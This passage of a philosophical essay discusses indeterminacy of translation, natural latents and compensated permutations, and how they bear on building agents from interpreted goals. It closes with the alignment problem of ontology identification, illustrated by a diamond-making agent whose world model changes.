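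The tie affects the agent's choice only when the utility function assigns different utilities to states that the symmetry exchanges. If the agent had valued both rooms equally and wanted only to stay out of a corridor between them, exchanging the rooms would have left every utility unchanged.

A symmetry is easy to confuse with a compensated permutation because both relabel things without changing any prediction. Suppose an interpreter swaps rooms 1 and 2 in both the map and the utility function, so that being in "room 2" is now worth 1.

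| Where the interpreter exchanges rooms 1 and 2 | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 1 | 0 | stay |
| in the map and the utility function | 1 | 0 | stay |
| in the map only | 0 | 1 | switch |

If the interpreter exchanges the rooms in both places, the two changes cancel, as they do when an interpreter reassigns "London" and "is foggy" together. This kind of exchange is possible in any model, including the corridor, and never affects the choice. Exchanging the rooms only in the map is a partial permutation. It would produce a poor score in the corridor, but here the symmetry leaves the score unchanged, even though the exchange reverses what the agent does.

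No new model could break the symmetry between *i* and −*i* in the complex numbers. Field describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a community of English speakers that loses contact with everyone else before the invention of complex numbers. They later develop the same theory, but write the two square roots of −1 as / and \ instead of *i* and −*i*. Field thinks the symmetry means that nothing could make /, rather than \, the right translation of *i*. A ticket that pays £10 if / is *i* would therefore be a bet that no one could settle. The agent in the two rooms is in a different position, because its rooms turned out to differ.

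### Remembering the starting room

De Blanc's score compares two models without considering the agent's history. Suppose the agent remembers that it started in room 1 and has switched once. It must now be in room 2. It should switch back, whatever colour the light is, and it doesn't need to know whether room 1 is A or B.

The agent may be able to work that out too. Suppose it saw ten lights before it left room 1 and remembers that eight were red. Under the old model, this was just chance. Under the new model, the sequence is 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely in room A as in room B, so room 1 is almost certainly room A. The agent should use the map that matches A with 1, even though the other map has the same score.

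An agent that remembers eight red lights but never knew which room it was in can conclude that it started in room A, but not whether that was room 1. To work that out, it needs a memory that connects the old label to a particular occasion, which it can then describe using the new model.

Such an agent would also have behaved differently before it changed models. It would have known it was in room 1 and stayed there, whereas an agent that wanted room 2 would have switched once and then stayed. So the memory that breaks the tie between the maps would already have let an observer tell from the agent's behavior which room it wanted.

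An interpreter who still wants to swap the rooms can swap them in both the agent's memory and its goal, and will still expect the agent to switch back.

### When translation is certain to work

The two rooms caused trouble because, with its old model, the agent could not tell them apart by looking. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's if observations reveal those concepts in the right way. They start from a problem they associate with Quine, that two models can make the same predictions but have very different internal structures. They note that people's concepts largely agree in practice, as shown by babies' ability to learn a new word from a handful of examples.

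A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* for two observations if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For an agent that knows the latent, each observation gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough on its own to work out the latent.

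Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observations are the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas. The agent can work out the temperature almost exactly from either portion. Once it knows the temperature, it can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from those of the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to everything the two observations might show, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

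1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Each observation reveals its value, so that value is information the two observations have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the value of Alice's.
2. Suppose instead that Alice knows her latent will translate whatever Bob does. He might use the first observation itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. The first observation must then determine the value of Alice's latent.
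3. He might equally use the second observation, so that must determine it as well. Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and is natural.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other. Their values then correspond one to one, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The majority is almost always the same in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first majority.

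A natural latent can't produce a tie like the one between the rooms. If swapping two of its values left all the predicted observations unchanged, nobody could tell from an observation which value was the real one, and redundancy would fail. Redundancy fails in the old model of the rooms because both rooms produce the same lights. In the new model, an agent that stays in one place can identify its room from the first 500 lights or from the next 500, so "being in room A" is very nearly a natural latent.

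The theorem still can't connect the old rooms with the new ones, because the two models predict the observations differently. Under the old model, a mostly red first batch is no evidence about the second batch, while under the new model it means the second will almost certainly be mostly red too. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about these two observations, but an agent often prefers a new model because the old one predicted something badly.

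The theorem is more useful where an old theory predicted well. Suppose de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent adopts a quantum model that agrees with its classical one about two portions of the gas. Whatever quantity in the new model explains what the two portions have in common will approximately determine the temperature, so the agent can keep pursuing its goal without having to find atoms in the new model.

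The same reasoning gives a partial guarantee for "mass". Weighing a slow-moving probe on Monday and again on Tuesday measures the same quantity, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same results. Any quantity that a later theory uses to explain what those weighings have in common must therefore nearly determine Newtonian mass at low speeds. Proper mass and relativistic mass both do, but the theorem gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other once the laser has pushed the probe to 0.6 times the speed of light.

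Wentworth and Lorell add that natural latents don't always exist, and that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Their theorem doesn't rule out a compensated permutation, because it is about matching the values of quantities, not the objects that have them. An interpreter who swapped the gas and the Moon throughout would still expect Alice and Bob to turn up the heating at the same moment.

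## What if an agent is built or instructed from one of the readings?

A reading has no effect on the agent it describes, but it can affect a second agent that somebody builds from it. Suppose an agent looks after a hutch and has been told, "Keep at least three gavagai in here". When a fox takes two of the three rabbits, the agent fetches two more. An interpreter who watches this writes down that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", and adds that the agent counts all the parts of one rabbit as one. Together, these two claims explain why the agent fetched more rabbits when only one was left.

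A builder then copies only the first entry into the specification of a new agent: "Keep at least three undetached rabbit parts in the hutch." After the fox's visit, the new agent does nothing, because the surviving rabbit's two ears and four feet are still attached and already exceed the required three parts. The first agent would have gone out to get two more rabbits.

### Taking the words at face value

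In "Ontological Relativity", Quine held that it makes sense to say what a word refers to only relative to a background language. The interpreter explains "gavagai" with the English words "undetached rabbit part". We could ask what those words refer to, and then ask the same about the words in the answer, but in practice we stop by taking the words of our own language at face value.

The interpreter's entry for "gavagai" was acceptable only alongside the unusual entry for counting, which the builder replaced too soon with the ordinary English "three". Once the new agent is running, nobody is left to adjust how it counts. If the builder has connected "part" to a detector for ears and feet, and "three" to a counter of detections, the agent will stop after detecting three ears or feet.

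Quine thought the same trick was possible within one language. In passages from *Pursuit of Truth* reprinted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he points out that we can translate English "perversely into English" by translating into the jungle language with one manual and back with another. "There are at least three rabbits in the hutch" might become "There are at least three undetached rabbit parts in the hutch, no two of them from the same rabbit". The builder could safely have used this sentence at face value, because it is true exactly when the hutch contains at least three rabbits. Without the last clause, it would also be true of a hutch with only one rabbit, since one rabbit has at least three parts.

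Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, describes a computer program that translates German into English as well as a skilled human, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would still be very useful, since a secretary could delete the prefix. Bostrom uses the example to criticise Quine's idea that a good translation manual is one that helps people converse and negotiate. The example also matters to anyone who writes specifications, because the result can depend heavily on the reader. A machine that takes "It is not the case that the gate is locked at night" literally will leave the gate unlocked.

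### Orders and reports

Quine's thesis rules out mixing translation manuals. In its late form, the thesis is that two manuals might each fit everyone's behaviour and yet not be "usable in alternation, from sentence to sentence, without issuing in incoherent sequences". Pagin (1995), in *Offentlighet och obestämdhet hos språklig mening*, compares this with the 1960 version, in which the rival manuals translate the same sentence by English sentences that aren't even loosely equivalent. Pagin's reconstruction combines the two versions. Manuals are compatible if they give intuitively equivalent translations of every sentence, so that a translator can switch between them without becoming incoherent. According to Bostrom, ordinary translators face a mild version of the problem when a recurring phrase has two good renderings. Either may work, but only if the translator uses it throughout the text.

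An incoherent sequence might go like this. An owner wants to keep three rabbits and give any others to a neighbour, but hasn't looked in the hutch, which contains only one. The owner asks how many gavagai there are, and the agent, which counts ears, feet and tails, answers seven. The owner, who counts rabbits, tells it to give four of them to the neighbour. The agent can't hand over four attached parts without the rest of the rabbit, so it hands over the whole rabbit and reports that no gavagai are left, although the owner expected three.

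The conversation would have gone well if both had counted rabbits or both had counted parts. An owner who counts parts wants 21 parts.

| Owner counts | Agent counts | Agent's first report | Owner's order | Rabbits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | rabbits | one | get two more | 3 |
| parts | parts | seven | get fourteen more | 3 |
| rabbits | parts | seven | give four away | 0 |
| parts | rabbits | one | get twenty more | 21 |

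Quine judged communication partly by how smoothly conversation runs and how often people can predict each other's reactions. By that standard, the first two rows are equally good, at least as long as no rabbit loses a foot.

Compensated permutations disrupt communication less. If one speaker exchanges the rabbit and the fox throughout the language and another doesn't, every complete sentence still has the same truth condition for both, so they can give each other orders and reports without misunderstanding.

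Alternating between the schemes can still go wrong when a pronoun links two sentences. Suppose someone says, "The rabbit is in the left burrow. Catch it." A listener applies the exchanged scheme to the first sentence, so "the rabbit" refers to the fox. The listener then returns to the standard scheme for the second sentence, which gives "catch" its ordinary meaning, but still takes "it" to mean the fox. As a result, the listener goes after the fox.

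Leaving the choice of scheme open for each word separately doesn't help. Williams notes that an interpreter could accept that one of two whole theories of truth is correct, without saying which, and rely on whatever follows from both. Doing this word by word loses the link between each reassigned name and the predicates that compensate for it. In "The rabbit is in the left burrow", the name and the predicate can each follow either scheme, which gives four combinations. Two make the sentence true when the rabbit is on the left, and the other two make it true when the fox is.

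Williams also suggests that Davidson could have treated theories of truth as tools that are acceptable to use whether or not they are true. Similarly, two stories can be equally good at sending a child to sleep even if they contradict each other, but reading alternate pages from each will work less well.

### Permuting the whole machine

A defender of permutations can object that all these failures come from mixing schemes. If the builder swaps everything, including the words connected to the sensors and motors, the second agent should behave just like the first.

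Suppose an agent's job is to take the rabbit to the vet when it is injured and to leave the fox alone. The agent has three components.

- The camera stores the record "rabbit injured" when the rabbit is injured, and "fox injured" when the fox is.
- The planner responds to "rabbit injured" with the command "fetch rabbit", and ignores "fox injured".
- The arm responds to "fetch rabbit" by lifting the rabbit, and to "fetch fox" by lifting the fox.

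The builder of a second agent can swap "rabbit" and "fox" in any of these components. A camera with the words swapped stores "fox injured" when the rabbit is injured, a planner with them swapped responds to that record with "fetch fox", and an arm with them swapped lifts the rabbit on that command.

| Components exchanged | When the rabbit is injured | When the fox is injured |
|---|---|---|
| none | lifts the rabbit | does nothing |
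| camera, planner and arm | lifts the rabbit | does nothing |
| planner only | does nothing | lifts the fox |
| camera and planner | lifts the fox | does nothing |
| planner and arm | does nothing | lifts the rabbit |

The second row doesn't depend on the details of the example. Let *s* be the function that maps each situation to the record the camera stores, *p* the function from records to commands, and *a* the function from commands to movements. In a situation *w*, the first agent's movement is *a*(*p*(*s*(*w*))). Let *f* be the relabelling of records and commands.

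1. The new camera stores *f*(*s*(*w*)).
2. The new planner undoes the relabelling, applies *p* and relabels the result, so its command is *f*(*p*(*s*(*w*))).
3. The new arm undoes the relabelling and applies *a*, so the movement is *a*(*p*(*s*(*w*))), as before.

If the builder leaves the arm as it was, the last step gives *a*(*f*(*p*(*s*(*w*)))) instead, and the agent lifts the fox.

The defender is right that a complete exchange changes nothing the agent does, but the builder probably has not made an agent whose goal is about the fox. In the fully exchanged machine, an injury to the rabbit produces the record "fox injured", and the command "fetch fox" moves the arm to the rabbit. A newcomer studying it would naturally translate its label "fox" as "rabbit". On a causal theory of reference, the builder has only changed the spelling of two labels. A Quinean would predict the same movements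 but would reply that the newcomer's translation is one of many acceptable ones.

A real builder is more likely to produce the case in the third row. If the builder buys a camera and an arm, their labels are already connected to rabbits and foxes in the usual way. If the builder then writes the goal from an interpreter's exchanged reading, only the planner changes, and the agent looks after the wrong animal.

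The defence also works less well for rabbit parts. A builder who copies the interpreter's rule for counting will get a hutch agent that behaves correctly, but nobody has a complete list of the adjustments needed for the rabbit-parts reading. The builder may discover a missing adjustment only when the new agent does something odd.

### An agent that makes diamonds

Schemes can also diverge when nobody has swapped anything. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make artificial agents pursue the goals their designers intend, illustrate this with an agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. They use "ontology identification" for the problem of finding what a goal is about in whatever world model the agent has.

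Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's world model, every atom is a basic item with an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 items whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 items. The agent later adopts a model made up of protons, neutrons and electrons. If that model has no type-6 items, the count is zero whatever the agent does.

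If an agent could consider only models of a world made of basic atoms, it might explain the evidence for nuclear physics by concluding that an enormous computer made of basic atoms was simulating that physics and controlling what the agent's camera showed. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, but it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do.

Part of this difficulty concerns reference. The designers had no doubts about ordinary diamonds, and a ring that contained a diamond before the discovery of nuclei still contains one. But the goal still uses the old scheme for matter, while the agent's beliefs use a new one. The designers could rewrite the goal so that it counts nuclei with six protons, or they could keep the goal and add a rule to the new model that labels each such nucleus, with its electrons, as a type-6 item. The agent makes diamonds in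 both cases, just as the owner and the agent at the hutch could agree on either way of counting.

A compensated permutation doesn't change what the agent does here either. Silicon has atomic number 14, and each atom in a silicon crystal is bonded to four others in the same arrangement as in diamond. If the designers swap the numbers 6 and 14 everywhere, including in the software for the sensors and tools, the agent still makes diamonds, but if they swap them only in the goal, it makes silicon crystals.

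The rest of the difficulty is ordinary under-specification. About 98.9 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, which has an extra neutron. Designers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have said whether both should count. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a natural diamond adds to the total only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which is true of about 95 per cent of atoms (0.989⁵). An agent that counts only carbon-12 therefore has a reason to break up natural diamonds and rebuild them from purified carbon-12, while an agent that counts both kinds does not. Relabelling can't determine which goal is right, because the two goals have different truth conditions and the designers never chose between them.

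Some gaps in the definition were there before the agent learned anything new. Lonsdaleite is a rare form of carbon in which every atom inside the crystal is bonded to four other carbon atoms, as in diamond, but in a hexagonal arrangement. The original definition counts it as diamond. A designer who wanted only ordinary diamond just has to add that requirement.

The line between the two parts isn't sharp. A designer who repairs the goal by counting every nucleus with six protons as carbon has already decided that the number of neutrons doesn't matter. That decision is easy for diamonds, but similar ones can be harder. An agent told to protect people might start to represent minds as collections of separate abilities, and would then have to decide whether a chimpanzee has enough of them to count as a person. It could ask its designers, but if its model contains only particles, it would first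 have to work out which particles make up the designers.
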